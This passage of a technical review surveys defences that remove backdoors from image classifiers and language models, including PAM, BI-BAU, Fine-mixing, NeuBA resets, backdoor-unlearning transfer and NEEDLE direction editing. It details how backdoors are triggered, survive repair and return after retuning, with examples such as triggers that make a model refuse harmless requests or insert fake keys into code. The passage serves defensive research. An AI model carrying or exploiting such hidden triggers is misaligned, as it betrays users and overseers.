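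This is only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the experiment used unusual airplanes rather than triggered images. The team could also train on nearly the whole original dataset, so it could move every weight a long way and still recover a usable network. A defender with 1,000 clean images is much less able to do this. In the language models that Chen and colleagues studied, weight distance was a poor predictor of relearning.

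### Path-aware minimization

Path-aware minimization (PAM), proposed by Min and colleagues in the same paper, tries to make a repair hold even after a step back towards the poisoned weights. It needs triggered images, so the defender first runs BTI-DBF to reconstruct a likely trigger, adds it to clean images and keeps their true labels. PAM then starts from the poisoned weights W₀ and repeats these steps:

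1. Draw a small batch from the clean images and the reconstructed triggered images.
2. Compute the difference W₀ − W between the poisoned weights and the current ones.
3. Take a temporary step of length ρ towards the poisoned weights:

   W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

4. Compute the gradient of the classification loss at W̃.
5. Return to W and apply that gradient there: W ← W − η·(gradient at W̃), where η is the learning rate.

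At the start, W equals W₀, so the direction in step 3 is undefined and the first update has to be an ordinary one.

PAM's temporary step back toward the poisoned weights keeps training going after the gradient would otherwise have become small. Suppose a patched frog image has a frog score of 3 and an airplane score equal to a single "patch weight", which was 5 in the poisoned network. Ordinary training with the trigger has lowered this weight to 0, so the network gives "frog" a probability of 95% and the gradient is small. If PAM steps back to a patch weight of 2, the probability is only 73% and the gradient is more than five times as large. Training therefore continues, and the gradient becomes as small as before only when the patch weight reaches −2. This gives the repaired network a margin if its weights later move back toward their old values.

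On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, the average attack success rate (ASR) after PAM rose from 2.24% before retuning to 4.55% afterwards. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR rose from 1.56% to 7.48% with retuning, and clean accuracy fell by almost five points.

The direction of the temporary step was essential. The team kept the same kind of reconstructed triggers but replaced this step with the one from sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which moves in the direction that raises the loss most. The attack success rate after retuning then averaged 96.5%. Reconstructed triggers alone, as in BTI-DBF, were also not enough.

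The length of the step matters too. These are the results for the Blended attack, in per cent:

| ρ | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning | Clean accuracy before retuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.33 | 33.29 | 94.03 |
| 0.3 | 2.07 | 10.06 | 93.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2.69 | 93.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 2.62 | 92.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 91.99 |

For the main CIFAR-10 results, the team set ρ to 0.5 for Blended and SSBA and to 0.9 for BadNets and LC. A defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so these results are somewhat optimistic. The team advises raising ρ as long as clean accuracy, which a defender can check, stays above a chosen limit such as 92%.

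### Retuning tests by other teams

PAM did much worse when another team tested it against a wider range of attacks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the retuning test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10. PAM's average ASR was 12.86% before retuning and 45.18% afterwards, and clean accuracy fell by seven points. ASR returned to only 19.40% for WaNet but to 82.50% for Refool, which uses a reflection in the image as its trigger. The team blames the trigger reconstruction, which works poorly when the trigger shares features with ordinary images.

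Even with exact repair, the attack success rate averaged 10.04% after retuning. Eight of the ten attacks were below 3%, but Refool returned to 70.80%. Either repair with the real trigger did not fully erase this backdoor, or a reflection is so easy to learn that a clean network would also pick it up from a few examples. Retuning a clean network on the same Refool images would show which explanation is right.

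Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, BI-BAU, which is a form of forced departure with a chosen direction. It alters clean images until the poisoned network misclassifies them, then trains the network to give these altered images their true labels. With d for the difference between the poisoned and current weights, one term in its loss is

1/(1 + dᵀFd)

The matrix F is large in directions where a small change to the weights strongly affects the predictions for the altered images. The term therefore rewards distance only in directions that probably matter for the backdoor. A second term discourages movement in directions that matter for clean images. D3, however, treats all directions within the head alike.

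In an ablation with four attacks, training on altered images without these additions left an ASR of 65.67% after retuning. The full method left 5.50% but lowered clean accuracy by one point more. Part of the improvement may come from another addition, which makes the altered images more like triggered ones. Over all ten attacks, one version of BI-BAU left an ASR of 12.48% after retuning, close to exact repair, and lowered clean accuracy by about six points.

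*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a large model that processes both images and text. After either of two pruning defences, training on as few as 50 poisoned examples brought the backdoor back to a high ASR. The backdoor returned much more slowly after OrthoPurify, which removes certain directions from the weights. The comparison covered an unrepaired model and three repaired ones, so it does not show how fast a clean model would have learned the same trigger.

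These tests cover only one reset method, FST. Wei and colleagues tested D3 against a backdoor that the attacker had strengthened before the repair, but they did not measure how fast the backdoor returns afterwards. They also plotted the features of triggered BadNets images after D3 and found them back among their true classes. This is encouraging, but such a plot could miss a weak remaining response to the patch. Min, Pham and Sun judged ULRL by its ASR and clean accuracy. Like FST, both methods concentrate on the head, which is reason to suspect that they leave much of the extractor's response in place.

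### What does fast relearning prove?

Fast relearning is good evidence that part of the backdoor remains, provided that a clean network learns the same trigger slowly under the same conditions. It doesn't show where in the network that part is. The repair might also have made the network unusually quick to learn any new pattern. Retuning the repaired network on a trigger the attacker never used would test this. If the network learned the new trigger just as quickly, traces of the old one would not explain the speed.

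Slow relearning is weaker evidence of erasure because exact repair trains the network to give triggered images their true labels. The network may therefore have learned to resist the trigger while still detecting it. Some results fit this explanation. For example, after retuning with the Blended trigger on ResNet-18, the exactly repaired network had an attack success rate of 4.93%, lower than the 8.12% of a network that had never been poisoned.

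Zhu and colleagues define a backdoor as completely removed when the repaired network's outputs match a clean network's on both clean and triggered images. But a suppressed backdoor can meet this definition too, as the three-feature example shows. They therefore also compared activations inside the networks, using a coefficient between 0 and 1 that is higher when the repaired network still reacts to the trigger as the poisoned one did. The table lists this coefficient alongside their retuning results, with the ASR in per cent.

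| Repair | BadNets, coefficient | BadNets, ASR after retuning | WaNet, coefficient | WaNet, ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 0.62 | 3.60 | 0.58 | 6.90 |
| BTI-DBF | 0.16 | 88.60 | 0.22 | 97.70 |
| SAU | 0.17 | 96.90 | 0.18 | 96.10 |
| BI-BAU | 0.15 | 3.60 | 0.18 | 12.80 |

The activation and retuning measures give conflicting results. Judged by activations, ANP left the most of the backdoor in place, but retuning hardly revived it. SAU's activations looked almost as clean as BI-BAU's, yet retuning brought its backdoors back almost completely. At least one measure is therefore a poor test of erasure, and a repair that does well on only one has not been shown to erase the backdoor.

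ANP's 3.60% for BadNets also differs from the 100% that Min and colleagues measured. Pruning had lowered clean accuracy by almost four points in the newer test but by only 0.3 points in Min and colleagues' test, so the heavier pruning may have removed more of the backdoor.

### If the attacker cannot retrain the model

If a model's weights will never change again, its ordinary ASR is more relevant than its ASR after retuning. But even then, a low ASR on the original trigger does not fully guarantee safety, since Min and colleagues showed that attackers can sometimes activate a suppressed backdoor without changing any weights.

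An attacker who can add training data gains less from a suppressed backdoor than the retuning results suggest. Five BadNets images fully restored the backdoor in most repaired networks, but ten would have considerably raised the attack success rate of a clean network. An attacker who can add five images can probably add ten or twenty, and then doesn't need the old backdoor. A suppressed backdoor is more useful to the attacker with an attack like Blended, where one image was enough to restore it.

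A suppressed backdoor is more worrying if the owner later fine-tunes the repaired model on new data. Data from the web may contain a few triggered images, which could restore the backdoor. Clean data might also restore it, as it did for the forgotten airplanes, although Siddiqui and colleagues found a weaker effect with images the network had not trained on before. For backdoors, longer clean training raised the ASR again with FT-init and FE-tuning on GTSRB, but not after PBP on malware. An owner who plans further training therefore has more reason to accept the lower clean accuracy of a thorough repair than one who will leave the model unchanged.

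## What happens when these methods meet language models?

A reset requires little retraining in a language model that classifies text, but it is probably impractical in one that generates text. A pretrained encoder such as BERT turns a text into a feature vector, and users attach a new output head with a few classes for each new task. The head of a generative model scores every token in the vocabulary, and it was trained on far more text than a defender can check. There seem to be few or no tests of head resets, layer resets or distance penalties on generative models. Recent defences for these models mostly plant a known backdoor and then remove it, or edit the weights directly.

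### A new head for every encoder

People who fine-tune a downloaded encoder on clean data already do what FT-init does, because the new head starts out random. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) designed NeuBA, an attack that survives this fine-tuning. During pretraining, the attacker trains the encoder to map any text containing a trigger to a fixed vector, which doesn't require knowing the later task. The triggers for BERT are six rare symbols, including ≈ and ⊗.

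Any new head must give these vectors some label. Suppose one trigger produces the vector v and another produces −v. In a two-class task, a linear head without a bias term gives them opposite labels whatever its weights are, so the attacker has a trigger for each label. NeuBA's vectors lie far apart for the same reason. Changing the random seed for fine-tuning could change a trigger's label, but most triggers still worked almost every time.

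The team fine-tuned the poisoned BERT on 67,349 clean film-review excerpts from SST-2. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 100% for the label "positive" and 93.0% for "negative". The amount of clean data mattered less than whether it contained the trigger. When the triggers did occur in the fine-tuning data, the average ASR was much lower, and below 20% on the Enron spam dataset.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also tested Re-init, which resets part of the encoder before fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues describe it as a reset of the higher layers, but the published BERT results come from resetting only the pooler, a small layer between the last of BERT's 12 Transformer layers and the head, with about 0.5% of the model's weights. Zhang's team also tried resetting the last Transformer layer, alone and together with the pooler, but resetting the pooler alone worked best. The table gives the ASR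 in per cent for each of the two labels.

| Task | Labels | No defence | Re-init | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | positive / negative | 100 / 93.0 | 58.0 / 7.2 | 8.7 / 12.5 |
| OLID, toxic posts | toxic / not toxic | 99.9 / 91.9 | 26.6 / 75.9 | 9.3 / 44.6 |
| Enron, spam | spam / not spam | 99.2 / 92.5 | 26.7 / 1.9 | 2.1 / 2.0 |

Re-init left accuracy on SST-2 at 93.2% and changed the scores on the other two tasks by at most half a point. But the protection was uneven, probably because the 12 layers below the pooler still gave all texts with the same trigger a similar vector. The new pooler and head then had to assign that vector to one label or the other. A real defender also could not have known that the pooler was the best choice, because finding that out requires the triggers.

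On VGGNet, an image network, the attack still succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on all three tasks after the last layer was reset, and resetting more layers hurt accuracy. The researchers conclude that the NeuBA backdoor is concentrated in the top layers of BERT but not of VGGNet.

Re-init should do worse against layerwise weight poisoning, because replacing the pooler leaves the poisoned first layers unchanged. Li and colleagues found that their triggers changed BERT's summary of the text from those layers onwards, whereas RIPPLe's triggers had little effect in the first layers.

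### Resetting to the original weights

A defender can reset far more of a language model by restoring its original pretrained weights instead of inserting random ones. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, consider an attacker who downloads the official BERT, fine-tunes it on poisoned data and publishes the resulting classifier. The defender also downloads the official BERT and combines the two models:

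w_mixed = m·w_poisoned + (1 − m)·w_original

For each weight, m is randomly set to 0 or 1. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on 64 clean examples.

Starting at zero, the defender raises the share of weights kept from the poisoned model until clean accuracy passes a chosen minimum. In one test on SST-2, the best share was about 20%, so the reset covered about four fifths of the weights, whereas adaptive layer-wise initialization replaced only about a fifth of an image network with random values. The team also tried setting weights to zero before fine-tuning. With the same minimum accuracy, this left the ASR at 100% on SST-2, because zeroing enough weights to remove the backdoor would have taken clean accuracy below the minimum.

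Rare trigger words need separate treatment. A language model represents each token by a vector called an embedding. If a trigger word never occurs in the 64 clean examples, fine-tuning does not usefully correct its embedding. An additional step, E-PUR, measures how far each word's embedding has moved from the original and divides this distance by the logarithm of the word's frequency in ordinary text. It then restores the original embeddings of the 200 words with the highest ratios. In one poisoned model, the trigger word's ratio was 0.44 and all others were below 0.1. Against an attack that changes only the trigger's embedding, E-PUR lowered the ASR after mixing from 44.63% to 14.25%.

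These are the averages over seven attacks on three review-classification tasks, in per cent:

| Dataset | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after Fine-mixing | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100 | 16.64 | 91.70 | 89.53 |
| IMDB | 99.99 | 17.92 | 93.28 | 91.56 |
| Amazon | 100 | 12.03 | 95.46 | 93.55 |

Some of the remaining ASR is ordinary misclassification, since the repaired classifiers also get 6% to 10% of clean reviews wrong. But one IMDB backdoor still had an ASR of 66.19% after repair.

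Fine-mixing also worked against layerwise weight poisoning. On SST-2, it lowered the ASR from 100% to 15.77%, while accuracy fell by two points. Its reset is spread over all layers, so it does not depend on the backdoor being near the top. Restoring randomly selected weights worked better than restoring weights chosen by how far they had moved, with an average ASR of 16.64% against 25.42%. The gap grew when the attacker restrained the trigger's embedding to evade E-PUR, with an ASR of 21.85% for random selection and 59.46% for targeted selection.

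Backdoors were much harder to remove in tasks that compare two sentences. With 64 examples, Fine-mixing left an ASR of up to 88.71% on duplicate-question detection, even though the team accepted a loss of about ten points of accuracy. With 512 examples, the ASR for the same backdoor fell to 37.75%.

The method needs trusted weights for the exact model the attacker started from. It could not remove NeuBA, because in that attack the "original" weights already contain the backdoor. The defender also needs enough data to measure accuracy when choosing the share of weights to keep, and the team had a full validation set. With 64 examples, a measured accuracy of 90% has a standard error of almost four points, which is larger than the accuracy losses the team was trying to control.

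### What would resetting a generative head cost?

The table compares the ResNet-18 from the CIFAR-10 experiments with a much larger language model. The language model has 8 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a feature vector of length 4,096, roughly the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | 10 | 128,000 |
| Features | 512 | 4,096 |
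| Weights in the head | 5,130 | about 524 million |
| Share of all weights | 0.05% | 6.5% |
| Loss of a uniform guess, in nats | 2.3 | 11.8 |

The last row is the natural logarithm of the number of outputs. It is roughly the loss just after a reset to small random weights, when the head gives all outputs about the same probability.

The head must then relearn every token from the clean set. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 clean images provide 100 examples per class. For each of 128,000 tokens to be the correct answer 100 times, the defender would need 12.8 million tokens of text if all were equally common. But some tokens are rarer than others. If a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, a common approximation for language, getting 100 examples of the rarest token would take about 160 million tokens.

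Defenders usually have much less data. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) fine-tuned language models on 100 clean examples of at most 1,024 tokens each. That is at most 102,400 tokens in total, fewer than there are in the vocabulary in the table. If a reset head were retrained on that little data, many tokens would never be the correct answer, and the gradient would only push their scores down.

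Freezing the random head would be worse, because the extractor would have to match 128,000 random vectors. FE-tuning already lost almost 14 points of accuracy with 200 classes on Tiny-ImageNet and 13 points with 100 classes on CIFAR-100.

Distillation is appealing because the old model supplies a probability for every token at every position. But if the extractor stays fixed, a student trained to match the old head's scores would rebuild that head, including whatever the backdoor uses. The head is linear, so its scores on 4,096 sufficiently different feature vectors determine the whole matrix, apart from shifts that don't affect the probabilities.

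The expected benefit is also small. Suppose a trigger makes the model answer "I'm sorry" to harmless requests. The head must also turn the features for "sorry" into the word "sorry" in ordinary text, so clean training would restore that connection. If the layers below still produce those features when the trigger appears, the backdoor returns too, as in the worst case of the two-feature example. ULRL has a related problem. A backdoor that switches the output to French raises the scores of thousands of French tokens, so there may be no single output neuron that stands out.

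Some models, including Llama 3.2 1B and the Gemma family, use the same matrix for the head and the input embeddings. Resetting the head would also reset the embeddings, so every layer would receive meaningless vectors. A penalty that reverses the head would reverse the embeddings too. The defender could avoid this by first giving the head its own copy of the matrix, which takes about 1 GB for the dimensions in the table at 16 bits per weight.

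Pushing weights away from the poisoned model avoids the initial jump in loss that resetting layers causes, but D3's default settings do not suit language models. They turn off the clean-loss penalty only when the clean loss is below 0.1. A language model cannot reach this on ordinary text, because there are often several reasonable next words, and even a good model's loss is often around 2 nats per token. The penalty would therefore never turn off, so a defender would have to set the limit slightly above the model's starting loss.

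Memory is a smaller obstacle. FST and D3 need a reference copy of only the weights they penalize, again about 1 GB for the head. PAM needs a copy of the whole poisoned model, which takes 16 GB for 8 billion weights. Training such a model with the Adam optimizer already takes about 128 GB, so PAM's copy adds about an eighth.

Resetting middle layers could erase the knowledge their weights hold from pretraining, which a small clean dataset cannot replace. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) makes the same objection to defences that set randomly chosen weights to zero or to a clean model's values, since they may remove critical weights.

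### Removing a known backdoor to weaken unknown ones

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) that training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable others. They used two models from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. Each model had up to eight backdoors, which switched the output to French or German, made its tone positive or negative, put it all in upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Each trigger was a group of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

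To remove a backdoor, the team trained for 20 steps, each on 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, for a total of about 84 million tokens. In about 205 of the sequences (1%), the known trigger appeared partway through a web text, which then continued normally. A control run of vanilla fine-tuning on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors in place, even though it used far more data than any of the image experiments.

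On Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to suppress by removing a different backdoor. Their average attack success rate (ASR) was near 100% after the removal of any other type.

The team explains this by measuring how similarly two removals change the model. They profile each removal by computing how much it changes the activations of every attention head and MLP on triggered text, then sum the differences between two profiles to get a distance. When a different backdoor was being removed, a backdoor tended to survive until that removal's profile came close to the profile of its own removal, and then its ASR fell sharply. The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining ASR was 0.93 on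 Llama 3.1 8B and 0.72 on Gaperon-8B.

This correlation does not show why removal spreads. Two models that ignore the French trigger will both continue in English, so their activations are almost guaranteed to be somewhat similar. A defender also cannot calculate the distance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires the trigger and a successful removal to compare with.

Bouger and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant backdoors in a suspect model and then remove them, hoping to disable the attacker's as well. Most of their experiments planted all the backdoors together, whereas a defender would add new ones to a model that already had the attacker's. The Gaperon experiments are closer to this situation because the language triggers date from pretraining and the team added the others later. On the 8B model, removing the later lower-case backdoor reduced the attack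 success rate of both language backdoors.

The similarity between the triggers may explain part of the effect, since the model could learn to ignore groups of three odd words. When the team replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one.

The removal training takes little compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, training an 8-billion-weight model on 84 million tokens would take about three hours on one modern data-centre chip, although the memory needed would require several. Planting the backdoors took another 210 million tokens. During that stage, before any layer was reset, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7% to 70.0%. The removals lowered it by at most another half point. The team attributes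 the earlier drop to further training on web text rather than to the backdoors, but no run trained the original model on clean text alone, so the experiment does not separate the two.

Other groups have also planted a known backdoor and then trained it away, as in *Backdoor Collapse*, discussed earlier, and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026). *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with models that act as agents. Planting a known backdoor with a harmless response alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When up to four backdoors shared a model, planting erased only about 36%, but unlearning one known member of such a group still removed 52 of the 60 others.

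*Plato's Form* (2026) works on the weights instead. It simulates known attacks on a base model, combines the resulting weight changes into prototypes, and picks the prototype that best matches the suspect model. It then subtracts the matching components, but only in the layers that carry the backdoor signal most strongly. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the unknown backdoor has to resemble the simulated ones.

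### Editing out one direction

NEEDLE, the method of Kim and colleagues, removes a backdoor without training, but the defender must already know the trigger and how to insert it. It takes 100 prompts with and without the trigger and compares the model's average activations in each layer. The difference, after a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction b. NEEDLE then changes the weight matrices W that write to the residual stream so that

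bᵀW = 0

The edited matrices can no longer write anything along b.

The difficulty is that b overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE estimates four such directions, R, from refused and answered requests. With u for the part of b that lies outside them, the edit is

W_new = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖²

Suppose that b is (0.6, 0.8), the only refusal direction is (1, 0), and a layer writes the vector (2, 1). Its backdoor component is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting this component gives (0.8, −0.6), which cuts the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE instead subtracts a multiple of u = (0, 0.8), which gives (2, −1.5). The backdoor component is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2. NEEDLE's edit is larger than plain subtraction, and it grows as b moves closer to the refusal directions.

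The method edits layers 12 to 34 in order, correcting small changes in refusal as it goes. The team tested it on Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B with six backdoors, which paired three behaviours with two kinds of trigger. The behaviours were insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a fake password-like key into code. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) and the relative change in benchmark scores, both in per cent. CROW fine-tunes the model so that neighbouring layers have similar activations. BD-VAX compares clean and deliberately backdoored copies to find suspicious components.

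| Defence | Needs the trigger | Gemma, ASR | Gemma, scores | Qwen, ASR | Qwen, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50 | – | 99.08 | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.25 | +0.77 | 65.42 | +2.00 |
| Fine-tuning with the trigger | Yes | 29.42 | +0.70 | 29.58 | +1.90 |
| CROW | No | 5.00 | −14.80 | 63.25 | −4.49 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.58 | +1.64 | 27.75 | +3.89 |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.67 | −0.48 | 5.00 | −0.72 |

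Heavy retraining can also weaken a model's refusals, as with CROW, which raised Gemma's rate of harmful responses by 19.8 points.

NEEDLE's lead over fine-tuning with the trigger comes entirely from the code backdoors, where the comparison is uneven. Those backdoors activate only when a prompt contains the trigger and asks for code. NEEDLE estimated its direction from coding prompts, but the fine-tuning baseline added the trigger to general instructions, which mostly do not activate the backdoor, and fine-tuning left an ASR of 84% to 91.5% on code. On the other four backdoors, fine-tuning with the trigger left an average ASR of 0.25% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE. NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that it changes the model's ordinary answers much less than fine-tuning does.

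NEEDLE's worst result was an attack success rate of 15.5% on Qwen, for a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. This backdoor's direction lies mostly within the refusal directions that NEEDLE protects (average cosine 0.86). Only about half of the backdoor direction's length is left for u, so the edit has to be about twice as large.

NEEDLE also worked on a 12B model, where it lowered one backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 0.5%, and on two 4B models in which the attacker had trained all the weights. Editing every layer of Gemma, including the early ones, removed the insult backdoor completely but lowered benchmark scores by 4.05%, compared with 0.21% when only the default layers were edited.

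The default edit leaves the first 11 layers untouched, so they may still detect the trigger. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor returns after further training. They tested only backdoors with explicit triggers, and none were designed to evade this kind of edit. If an attacker spreads the signal over several directions, part of it might survive the edit.
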